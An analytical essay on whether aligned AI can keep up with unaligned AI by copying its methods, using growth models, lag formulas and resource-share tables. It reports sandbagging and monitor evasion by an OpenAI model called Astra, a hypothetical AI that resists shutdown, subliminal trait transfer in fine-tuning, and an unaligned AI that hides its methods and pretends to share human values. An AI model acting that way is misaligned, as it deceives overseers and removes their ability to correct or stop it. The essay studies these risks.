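| Excluded methods multiply output by 1.25 and improve by half a point a year | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All four cases look the same at the start, so measuring the alignment tax once, however carefully, cannot show which case applies.

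Removing human checks probably belongs in the last row, because it speeds up everything an AI does, including its research. Suppose a project takes ten days of machine work and one day of human review. An unaligned AI that skips the review finishes in ten days instead of eleven. If machine work becomes ten times faster while people review at the same speed, the unaligned side needs one day and the aligned side needs two. After another tenfold improvement, they need 0.1 days and 1.1 days, so the unaligned side is eleven times as fast. The aligned side could avoid this growing gap by letting other AI systems do most of the reviewing, if people can trust those systems.

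### Strategies that users cannot understand

Planning is another ability that improves everything else, and an aligned AI's constraints might rule out much of it. In the comments under Christiano's post, he and Wei Dai argued about whether an AI that defers to its users could match strategies that those users cannot follow. Dai described "cryptic strategies", long-term plans that an unaligned AI might find but that humans cannot observe or cannot understand. An AI that acts on what humans want would have no way to adopt such a plan.

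Christiano answered that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival had used to find the plan, instead of watching the rival and copying the plan itself. If this works, secrecy matters much less, because the aligned AI can find an equally good plan without seeing the original.

Dai asked how an aligned AI could use that procedure, since the unaligned AI searches for the best way to reach a fixed long-term goal, while the aligned AI has no such goal and serves what its users want in the near future. Christiano replied that it could search for plans that gather resources useful for many goals, leave the users in control, and let them decide later what to do. Even an AI that understood nothing about its users should be able to do at least that. He acknowledged that the strategy-stealing assumption takes for granted that such plans work as well as the rival's.

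Dai argued that an AI that relies on its users to recognise valuable resources will lose to one that plans far ahead with superhuman skill. He had in mind control of strategic locations, reputations, and technologies that take a long time to develop. Christiano thought that users would not have to recognise these resources one by one. If they expect what other AIs are gathering to be more useful than what their own AI is gathering, they will want theirs to gather the same things, and an AI that serves them well will do so.

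Dai replied with an analogy to chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may know that the program is building a better position, but this doesn't tell her what to move. All she can do is hand every decision to her own program, which plays to win without using her ideas about how to do it. Christiano had already said that he would have little time to continue, and the exchange stops there.

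The same discussion distinguished understanding a plan from being able to evaluate it. People understand a plan when they grasp the reasons for it themselves. They can evaluate it if they have a procedure, perhaps with help from other AI systems, that scores it reliably, even if nobody grasps the whole plan. Dai pointed out that an AI restricted to plans its users understand cannot use a superhuman strategy, and guessed that Christiano meant plans that people can evaluate. Christiano didn't use the terms this way, but the AI he had in mind would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgements would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful.

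Similarly, Dai's chess player could ask her own program to rate every possible move, play the highest-rated one, and keep the right to refuse. She would play almost as well as the program if she rarely refused. But her right to refuse would protect her only if the ratings were honest and she could tell when to distrust them. That is fairly easy in chess, because everyone agrees on what winning means and she can compare the ratings with the results of millions of games. Nobody could check ratings of thirty-year plans for a company or a country this way.

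Dai's argument is therefore stronger if the constraints require understanding. An aligned AI could not then use the best strategies, and since planning affects everything, the loss would probably grow every year. If evaluation is enough, Christiano's answer holds up, and the constraints impose an overhead in the form of the resources that go into evaluators. But people would then depend on evaluators whose work they cannot fully check, which raises the alignment problem again.

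Loosening the limits also carries a risk. Christiano defined what users want as what they would want after careful reflection. Dai objected that an AI might conclude that its user, on reflection, would prefer it to keep running, and might then resist when the user tried to switch it off. That AI would be more competitive, but it would no longer accept being switched off, which may be the limit people need most. Christiano answered that developers might want to enforce such a limit in every case as a safeguard, even where reflection would favour something else.

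### Unwanted traits in copied outputs

Copying can also change the aligned AI, depending on whether it learns a rival's method or trains on the rival's outputs. If its developers learn how a method works, rebuild it with their own data and run their own tests, only the idea passes between the two systems. An AI trained on a rival's outputs takes in whatever those outputs contain, including things nobody can see in them.

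Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a case of this and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then produces something unrelated, such as continuations of a series of numbers like 845, 778, 982. A second model, the student, trains on these numbers. When asked for its favourite animal afterwards, the student sometimes says it is the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in Gemma-3-4B, another small open model.

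The effect largely depends on a shared starting point. Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, or from closely matched ones, and generally did not otherwise. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and giving the teacher its trait shifts its weights by a small amount d. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers shifts the student's weights by roughly

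ηJᵀJd,

where J describes how a model's outputs respond to its weights and η is the size of the training step. The overlap between this shift and d is η|Jd|², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student towards the teacher as a whole, including its trait. If the student starts from different weights, the shift d has no particular meaning for it and the argument fails.

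Later work disputes how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. If this is right, developers might avoid the problem with another training method. But the paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the cause may be different in the GPT models where Cloud and colleagues found the effect.

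The need for a shared starting point protects an aligned AI less than it seems to. Aligned and unaligned systems could easily descend from the same open-weight model, or the unaligned one could be a copy of the aligned one whose limits someone had trained away. Filtering the data would not help much, because a list of numbers contains nothing suspicious to remove. Traits that do show in the outputs can spread without a shared starting point, so any model that trains on persuasive but misleading answers can learn to mislead.

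An aligned AI would therefore have to test for unintended traits when it trained on a rival's outputs, or give up this way of copying. Either way, it would copy more slowly than the record of open-weight developers suggests.

Methods can have side effects too, even when the developer uses only its own data. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, an OpenAI study (Pachocki et al., 2026), found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text that models have written can both increase a model's control over its visible reasoning. Both techniques are standard, and both can make a model harder to supervise.

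### Readable reasoning as a constraint

Many current models write out intermediate steps, their chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. Some aligned developers might therefore require their models to reason in text that people can read, though this requirement already has drawbacks.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, described a technique that OpenAI used for part of GPT-6 Astra, which he called recurrent depth or looped Transformers. A standard model passes each piece of text through all its layers once, writes the next piece of its reasoning, and starts again. A looped model passes the text through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Each pass does some of the reasoning, but the intermediate results are numbers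 that no person can read. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so a developer that refused the technique would need two to ten times as much for the same performance.

OpenAI has tried to keep the benefits of looping while limiting the damage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said they had restricted looping so that Astra's reasoning would remain legible. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that the new design lets a model think longer before each visible step, which seems to make it more capable and may make it less transparent. OpenAI treats looping as a method it can adapt with some sacrifice, while its critics think a developer committed to readable reasoning should refuse it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that, if the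 reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report on such changes.

Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. It also reported that Astra was better aligned overall than Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised limits, and said that preserving readable reasoning remained a core research goal.

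The safety overview doesn't attribute the decline to looping, and Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The November study supports him in part. It found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without visible text, but so does a base model that predicts text better. The study, which relied on two indirect and admittedly imperfect measures, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up. In line with this, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI's report, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

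A ban on unreadable reasoning could fit more than one of the three cases. If looping brings a one-time saving of 50%, the ban halves what a given amount of computing power can do, and the gap stays that size. If each generation does more of its reasoning out of sight and benefits from it, the loss from the ban grows each time, and the gap compounds. The November study gives some reason to fear the second outcome, because the ability to reason without text improves as base models do. A developer that insisted on readable reasoning would have to hold back an ability that keeps growing even when nobody deliberately adds it.

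Competition also makes the ban hard to maintain. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". He wanted an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. If every developer kept such a standard, the constraint would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but the standard would not protect them against an unaligned AI that ignored it.

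### The time that testing takes

Developers of aligned AI also spend time testing their systems before using them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its model releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it paused many of the model's training and evaluation runs until it could move them to more secure systems.

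Such a delay leaves a fixed gap if it stays the same length, just as the open-weight developers' lag does. If testing always takes three months and the leader's productivity doubles every year, B stays at 0.84.

The delay stays the same only if developers can start on the next model while testing the current one. If they can't, every generation takes longer and the gap compounds. If each generation takes fifteen months instead of twelve, and productivity doubles each time, the aligned side completes eight generations in ten years while its rival completes ten, so B falls to 0.25.

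OpenAI's procedures suggest that some of the delay repeats. Its models must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Delaying public release costs revenue but doesn't stop research. Delaying use by employees also holds up whatever they would have built with the model, which matters more as AI systems do a larger share of the work on their successors. Developers who want to keep the delay fixed should therefore shorten the internal review first, or run it alongside other work.

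### What the unaligned side can copy back

An unaligned AI can also copy from an aligned AI, and it has no constraints that would stop it from using what the aligned AI invents. It can use better chips, drugs and algorithms. It can even use alignment research, since techniques that make a model follow instructions reliably would help it control the systems that work for it.

More research by the aligned side therefore does little to close a gap that comes from excluded methods. If both sides quickly copy every permitted method, U is the same for both regardless of who invented the methods, and B is still 1/M. The inventor still gets a head start. If the aligned AI's inventions raise productivity by 2% a year and its rival takes a year to copy them, they keep the aligned AI about 2% ahead. Excluded methods that improve by half a percentage point a year cancel this advantage in four years.

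Inventions that replace an excluded method are worth much more. Suppose the aligned side developed an automatic reviewer that was trustworthy and as fast as the agents it reviewed. The aligned AI would gain nearly everything its rival gains by skipping review. The rival could copy the reviewer but would gain nothing from it, because it already works without review. An aligned AI that wants to stop a gap from compounding should therefore focus its research on permitted substitutes for the methods it has to refuse, even when other projects promise larger gains.

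Some advantages of the aligned side are also hard to copy, because they depend on how many people share its values. People often prefer to work with those who share their values. Christiano noted that a rival can match this only if its own values are equally common, so a majority can copy such a strategy from a minority but not the other way round. An unaligned AI that few people would choose to support can pretend to share their values, but it has to keep up the pretence for as long as it wants their cooperation.

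## When growth speeds up or the leader guards its methods

The three-month testing delay leaves aligned AI at 0.84 of its rival's productivity if the rival's productivity doubles every year, but at 0.125 if it doubles every month. The measured lags among AI developers all come from years when leaders sold access to their models, published a good deal, and improved slowly enough for people to keep up. Copying may protect a laggard much less if the leader speeds up or stops sharing what it knows.

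### The same lag in a faster world

The formula that turns a lag into B is easier to use here with the leader's doubling time, D. For a laggard that is a time L behind,

B = 2^(−L/D).

A lag of four months, about the shortest of the recent estimates for open-weight models, gives these ratios:

| Leader's productivity doubles every | B with a 4-month lag | Lag that would keep B at 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
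| 12 months | 0.79 | 4 months |
| 6 months | 0.63 | 2 months |
| 3 months | 0.40 | 1 month |
| 1 month | 0.06 | 10 days |

The laggard in the middle column copies at the same speed in every row, so its lag in months stays the same, but its productivity relative to the leader's falls from four-fifths to a sixteenth.

This is the fixed lag in Nelson and Phelps's simplest model, from which they concluded that education has a higher return when the frontier moves faster. The same holds for anything else that shortens a lag. Cutting a month from a safety review raises aligned AI's productivity by about 6% if the frontier doubles every year, and by 100% if it doubles every month.

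A gap that opens this way can also close. If the leader's growth falls back to one doubling a year, the laggard returns to 0.79 of the leader's level four months later. A burst of growth does lasting harm only if the leader uses it to gain something permanent, such as resources that nobody owns yet.

How fast growth could become is very uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, with computing power held constant. It estimates about a 40% chance that at least three years of progress, at the recent pace, would fit into four months, and about a 10% chance that at least ten years would. A laggard four months behind could then be missing what used to be three years of progress. AI developers' effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) has grown about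 tenfold a year, so a four-month lag has meant roughly a twofold difference, while three years of progress would mean a thousandfold one. Effective compute is not productivity, so these figures don't give B, and Forethought warns that some of its inputs are guesswork.

Growth may not accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as better technology raising the growth rate of technology even when outside inputs, such as the number of researchers, stay the same. This only happens if a 1% larger stock of ideas speeds up discovery by more than 1%. Past estimates for software and AI algorithms suggest that it doesn't, unless other feedback loops help. Forethought's simulation includes such a loop, in which better software supplies more AI researchers, but it still gives a 40% chance that progress slows after the initial jump.

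### What has to speed up for the lag to shrink

For L to shrink in step with D, every stage of copying has to speed up as much as invention does. The laggard has to notice the new method, work out how it functions, rebuild it, test it and put it to use. Suppose AI can do three months of the work in a four-month lag, and the remaining month is a human approval process that doesn't get any faster. If AI work becomes twelve times faster, the leader doubles every month instead of every year, and the lag falls to 1.25 months. B is then 0.42, much better than the 0.06 it would be if the lag had stayed at four months, but approval now makes up four-fifths of the lag.

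The equations for copying lead to the same condition. Suppose all growth becomes ten times faster, so that the leader grows by 30% a year instead of 3% and the laggard's own efforts produce 20% instead of 2%. The growth gap δ rises from 1 point to 10. If the copying speed c stays at 4%, the long-run positions change as follows:

| Model | B with δ = 1 point | Lag | B with δ = 10 points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
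| Nelson-Phelps | 0.80 | 7 years | 0.29 | 4 years |
| Gompertz | 0.78 | 8 years | 0.08 | 8 years |
| Logistic | 0.75 | 10 years | falls to zero | grows without limit |

In the Gompertz row, the laggard again stays about eight years behind when growth speeds up and copying doesn't, but the leader now makes far more progress in eight years. The Nelson-Phelps laggard shortens its lag, because copying helps it more the further it falls behind, but not by enough to stop B from dropping. In the logistic model of Benhabib and Spiegel, copying can add at most 4 points a year against a growth gap of 10, so B falls from 0.75 to 0.34 after ten years and to about 0.03 after fifty.

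If c also rises tenfold, to 40%, every row returns to its old B and every lag shrinks to a tenth of its old length. So whether L shrinks along with D depends on whether c keeps up with growth. Some models of AI competition assume an answer. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower starts six months behind the leader and improves through its own research and by copying. Its research speeds up as its AI gets better, but copying closes a constant share of the distance to the leader. Copying therefore matters less and less as research accelerates, which may or may not be true of real developers.

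Daniel Kokotajlo's writing on this question is useful partly because he found a mistake in it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A three-year lead would then be worth as much as a 30- to 300-year lead was before, and he thought that might be enough for one project to take over the world.

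*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) acknowledges that the original essay confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas the leader has that its rivals lack, and the other is the time its rivals need to reach the leader's present position. If every project hoards its ideas, the lead in time stays fixed while the lead in ideas grows. The review compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the leader's lead in seconds shrinks.

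As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead, each idea raises productivity by 0.2%, and both sides gain 100 ideas a year. The lag is one year and B is 0.82. If both sides instead gain 1,000 ideas a year and nearly all of them are public, the leader is still about 100 ideas ahead, the lag shrinks to five or six weeks, and B barely changes. If both sides keep all their ideas secret, the lag is still a year, but the gap is 1,000 ideas and B is 0.14.

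A lag can shrink even if the laggard gets no better at copying, provided most progress is public. A reader of the review suggested that leaks might not speed up as much as technology does, which would let a leader keep more of its advances private. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but couldn't tell whether the effect would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

### Superexponential growth, trade and diffusion

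Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's August 2025 essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, considered a leader that pulls ahead without having better technology. If AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He noted that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. His charts use the equation

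Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting value and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two economies with 60% and 40% of world output follow this equation without trading or copying, and k is set so that they start out growing at 3% and 2% a year, the larger has 69% of output after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. A few months later its output becomes infinite, so the equation can describe only a limited period. Davidson thought that output would have to double every couple of years for a country to get nearly everything this way.

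The smaller economy in this example needs 16.7 years to reach the size at which the larger one started, and it stays exactly 16.7 years behind from then on. This fixed lag hurts it because D keeps shrinking. The smaller economy has the same technology and faces no alignment tax, so in this model its size alone causes the lag.

In Davidson's analysis of trade, countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the larger trading bloc outgrows the smaller. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it went alone, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by cutting itself off. Davidson thought the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies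 together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so a sudden end to trade would reduce output. Davidson supposed that it might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave their shares of world output unchanged. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months, and a leader that wanted dominance might accept that temporary loss.

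The trade objection is a serious obstacle for an unaligned AI that starts with 1% of all resources, as in Christiano's scenario. If its technology were no better than everyone else's, it would be the small economy that loses when trade is cut off. But cutting off trade protects the majority only if its members act together, and each of them would profit from trading with the AI while the others refused.

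Davidson found diffusion the most convincing objection, and he also gave several reasons why it would happen by default. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. If the American government stopped them, they would lose much of their revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese rivals. AI also needs workers, factories and raw materials to produce physical goods, and most of the world's supply of these is outside the United States. He imagined American AI telling workers in Germany how to build better robots with German machines, and those robots then building the next generation there.

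Rivals can also learn from the leader's products. They can take apart a chip, a phone or a robot, or buy access to an AI model and train their own models on its answers. Davidson thought that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power the model used to answer, made similar systems much easier to build.

A leading country could block these routes only with a large, coordinated effort, because it would have to forbid profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thought a small group that had seized power might do it, or an alliance might extend today's export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. He also expected many Americans to dislike the idea of making the whole world poorer, themselves included, to dominate other democracies. He was less certain about diffusion than about anything else in the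 essay.

His reasons mostly depend on the leader being divided, so they apply less to a single AI system, or many copies of one, which may have no competing sellers and no voters to object. Davidson wondered whether American companies could instruct their AI not to help foreign customers copy the new technology. An unaligned AI that sold its services would probably refuse such help without anyone telling it to.

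### Copying at human pace and at machine pace

Kokotajlo's original post also argued, in a part his correction did not change, that even if technology improves 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and successful spying won't become 10 to 100 times more common, because they depend on people and institutions that work as they always have. He recalled that England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. But those smugglers had decades and a whole economy to take from. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still did not test its first bomb until four years after the United States.

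A four-year lag was tolerable when the economy doubled about every thirty years, since the formula for B puts the laggard at 0.91 of the leader's level. If the economy doubled every year, the same lag would put the laggard at 0.06 of the leader's level.

Readers of Davidson's essay raised the same objection. Engineers need about as long to take apart and understand a product however quickly its maker is moving, so when the maker moves fast, the product is obsolete by the time they finish. Davidson replied that AI could do this work. If AI makes inventing a hundred times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because copying is the same work with some clues to start from. The two sides turned out to be imagining different laggards. The objection holds when people are copying a superhuman AI, while the reply holds when the laggard's own AI is nearly as good as the leader's.

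Evidence from AI developers suggests that some copying already runs at machine speed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three laboratories of distillation and reported a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is far more than a team of spies could have collected by hand, and a laggard with more computing power could process more of them. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), models trained on a stronger model's reasoning have matched and sometimes surpassed it at a fraction of the cost.

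Leaders can defend against copying. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes altering the reasoning that customers see, and models trained on the altered text learned less from it. Closed developers also show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, but in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rivals could still learn the ability from what remained visible. Legislators in the United States have proposed measures against extracting capabilities from closed models, a small step towards the coordinated effort that Davidson described.

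All of this concerns AI models that answer questions for paying customers. A rival that sells robots, or sells nothing, doesn't produce millions of answers that others can learn from. Copying a factory process still requires building a factory, so copying can speed up only as fast as construction does.

Copying at machine pace also has a weakness: the machines doing the copying belong to the laggard, so they get worse relative to the leader as the laggard falls behind. Suppose the copying speed is proportional to how good the laggard's AI is compared with the leader's, so that c = c₀B, where c₀ is the speed when the two are level. In the Nelson-Phelps model, copying adds c(1/B − 1) to the laggard's growth. With the new c, this becomes

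c₀B(1/B − 1) = c₀(1 − B),

which is the logistic model, with its ceiling on the help from copying. Distance still gives the laggard more to copy, but the AI it copies with is weaker by the same factor.

The laggard could soften this by renting better AI from someone else, as Davidson expects countries to do, though an unaligned leader may not offer any. It could also run more copies of its own AI, since humans and aligned AI would own most of the computing power in Christiano's scenario. That might make up for a large difference in quality, as long as the work can be split among many systems working at once and some of them are good enough to do it.

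### What an unaligned AI can hide, and what it has to show

An unaligned AI may be able to keep secrets better than any country or company has. Its research could take place inside a data centre, with no employees for a rival to hire away, and its copies might have no reason to defect. The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares the situation with hedge funds. A fund with 90% of the wealth can't keep that share by copying its competitors' trades if they hide them. If the aligned side searched for an equally good plan itself, as Christiano suggested, it would have to do all the work of invention, which copying was supposed to avoid.

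Secrecy hinders catch-up most when AI also improves itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models developers whose progress feeds the next round of their own research and, to varying degrees, that of others. When laboratories are closed, so that each gains strongly from its own progress but little from that of others, their capabilities gradually drift apart. In a simplified version, suppose two developers start with equal capability, and the leader's grows 20% per cycle while the laggard's grows 10%. With no exchange, the laggard is at 0.42 of the leader's capability after ten cycles and 0.01 after fifty. If the laggard also gains an amount equal to 5% of the leader's capability in each cycle, the ratio settles at 0.05/(0.20 − 0.10), or 0.5. If secrecy cuts that 5% to 0.5%, the ratio settles at 0.05.

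In this version, any leak, however small, keeps the ratio from going to zero. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly concludes that frontier companies slow developers with small budgets by hiding innovations, but that those developers still catch up in the long run unless the progress that everyone shares stops completely. Even so, a laggard's ratio could settle at 0.05, or catching up could take decades. The paper also points out that some innovations fit only one company's combination of models, hardware and software, so a rival gains little even if it sees them.

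An unaligned AI seeking influence needs chips, energy and factories, and unless it steals them, it has to earn or trade for them. Each way of earning reveals something. If it sells AI services, it gives customers outputs to train on. If it sells machines, buyers can take them apart, and if it manufactures in other people's factories, the owners can watch what it does. Its best choices would be activities that reveal results but not methods, such as trading in financial markets. Selling a new drug is a mixed case, because rivals can copy the molecule but can't tell from it how the AI found it.

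An unaligned AI could also earn nothing for a while if its developer kept funding it and nobody noticed it was unaligned. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2019 that DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. But the developer would have access to the AI's outputs and weights, and would be in the best position to copy it.

An appendix to Davidson's essay estimates how much a well-coordinated group could do before others caught up. He asked whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and thought that diffusion would trouble it less than it would a country, because a company can more easily avoid sales that help its rivals. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Then, before another company matched it, it would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined, which means more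 than about $400 trillion. It couldn't buy that much even by spending $1 trillion a year. But if it began with $1 trillion of capital that could build copies of itself, such as robots and robot factories, and this doubled every month for nine months, it would have

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson at first doubted this because he expected capital to double about once a year soon after AI reached human level, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that the relevant starting point was after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, when capital might double faster. He then thought the scenario more plausible, though still unlikely.

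The result depends as much on the length of the lead as on the doubling time. If rivals caught up after four months instead of nine, the company would have $16 trillion, or 4% of what everyone else owned. To pass $400 trillion in four months, its capital would have to double every two weeks.

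## From a technology gap to a share of resources

Even if copying works and the technology ratio B settles at 0.8, aligned AI and the humans it serves may lose most of what they own. Their share of the world's resources also settles if growth depends on human workers, who can't be manufactured, but it keeps falling for as long as the economy grows if the economy can build its own workers.

### When labour is scarce

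In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, people save a fraction s of output each year and turn it into capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Extra capital helps each worker less and less. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives the example of a third hammer for someone with two hands. Eventually saving does no more than replace worn-out capital and equip each worker to the latest standard. Output is then

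Y = A · L · (s/(n + g + d))^(α/(1 − α)),

where A is technology, L the number of workers, and α capital's share of income. As before, n, g and d are the growth of the workforce, the growth of technology and the rate at which capital wears out.

Two economies with the same saving and growth rates differ only in A and L. If the aligned side has 99% of the workers, it keeps producing 98.75% of total output when B is 0.8, and 98% when B is 0.5. These figures assume that better technology works like having more workers. If B instead compares output from the same labour and machines, the aligned side also ends up with less capital per worker, because each worker produces less output to save from. With α at one-third and B at 0.8, its output per worker is 0.72 of the leader's and its share of total output is 98.6%.

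Saving more doesn't change the growth rate here either. An unaligned AI with ten times humans' saving rate would end up about 3.2 times as rich per worker, a one-time gain that would raise its share from 1% to 3%.

Trammell thinks this model fits the past fairly well. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, and a review of 77 studies found that, at least in the United States, capital is a poor substitute for labour. If machines could already replace workers, every advance in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

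### When output can buy workers

If AI systems and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more of them. Labor then no longer becomes scarce relative to capital, so returns to capital need not diminish. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) sets out the simplest such model, the AK model. Output is A times capital, where A is the level of technology, so the growth rate is sA − d, where s is the saving rate and d is the depreciation rate. Better technology therefore raises the economy's growth rate as well as its output.

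Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put rough numbers on a version with two kinds of capital, AI workers and everything else. If an AI that does one person's work costs p dollars, their model gives

growth rate = 0.54 · A · s · p^(−0.7) − depreciation.

They estimate A from American output in 2019 and p at about $15,000. With a fifth of output saved and little depreciation, the economy grows 30% a year. A laggard with 0.8 of the leader's technology grows 24% a year. Copying may have stopped the technology gap from widening, but the laggard's resources still grow six percentage points a year more slowly, with no tendency to catch up.

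An alignment tax that falls only on the AI workers slows growth a little less, because it doesn't apply to the laggard's other capital. If supervision makes each AI worker 25% more expensive, the laggard grows at 0.86 of the leader's rate.

Trammell expects full automation to also slow or end the catch-up that poor countries achieve by adding equipment, without copying technology. If all countries had equally good technology, this would leave their incomes per person roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. A country with worse technology would lose ground.

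### How fast the odds fall

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, here the laggard's resources divided by the leader's. A 99% share means odds of 99. If the leader's resources grow at the rate G and the laggard's at BG, the odds shrink at the rate (1 − B)G. Counting time in doublings of the leader's resources, after N of them

odds = starting odds × 2^(−(1 − B)N).

So the odds halve every 1/(1 − B) doublings, which is every 5 doublings if B is 0.8, every 20 if it is 0.95 and every 100 if it is 0.99. For a given B, thirty doublings lead to the same share whether they take about 70 years, at 30% growth, or two and a half years, at one doubling a month. Counting in doublings is convenient because some models of automation have no steady growth rate. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data and capital build up together until output becomes infinite in finite time, which in practice would mean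 rapid doublings until they hit a physical limit.

In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Using all the sun's energy could raise output about a billionfold, if raw materials allow. That is about thirty doublings, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. With B at 0.8, the odds halve six times over thirty doublings, from 99 to 99/64, or 1.55, and the aligned share falls from 99% to 61%.

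Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that humanity uses around 0.01% of the energy that reaches Earth, which leaves room for about 13 doublings of energy use before anyone needs to go to space and about 43 in all.

| B | Share if labour stays scarce | After 13 doublings | After 30 | After 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 98% | 93% | 83% |
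| 0.80 | 99% | 94% | 61% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 98% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

These are doublings of the leader's resources, which start at 1% of the total. If the race instead runs until the two sides' combined resources have grown a billionfold, then when B is 0.8 the leader needs about 36 doublings, and the aligned share ends at 41%. When B is 0.95 or above, the choice of endpoint makes little difference.

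The formula can also be solved for c, the copying speed a laggard needs. To keep half of all resources after thirty doublings, the laggard needs a B of at least 0.78. In the Nelson-Phelps model, where B settles at c/(c + δ), this means c must be at least 3.5 times the growth gap δ. Keeping 90% takes a c of 7.7 times δ, and keeping 97% takes about 18 times. In the logistic model, c must be higher by δ in each case.

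These numbers are hard to reach. The middling country in Benhabib and Spiegel's data, which settles at 0.54 of the leader's productivity if the growth gap is one percentage point, would end up with less than 1% of resources. A developer four months behind a leader that doubles its productivity every year has 0.79 of the leader's productivity and would barely keep half.

### What the table assumes

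The table assumes that B is constant from the start, both sides are fully automated and save at the same rate, depreciation is negligible, investment is instant, and the two economies are separate and at peace. Some of these assumptions make the laggard's position look better than it would be, and others make it look worse.

Saving probably matters most. When growth comes from reinvestment, the laggard's growth rate relative to the leader's is B multiplied by the laggard's saving rate divided by the leader's. If B is 0.8 and the laggard saves 40% of its output while the leader saves 50%, the laggard grows at 0.64 times the leader's rate, and the aligned share after thirty doublings is 5% instead of the 61% it would be with equal saving rates. The laggard could make up for worse technology with a saving rate 1.25 times the leader's, but this would be impossible if the leader is an AI that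 already saves nearly everything, as an AI that wants influence and has no people to support may do.

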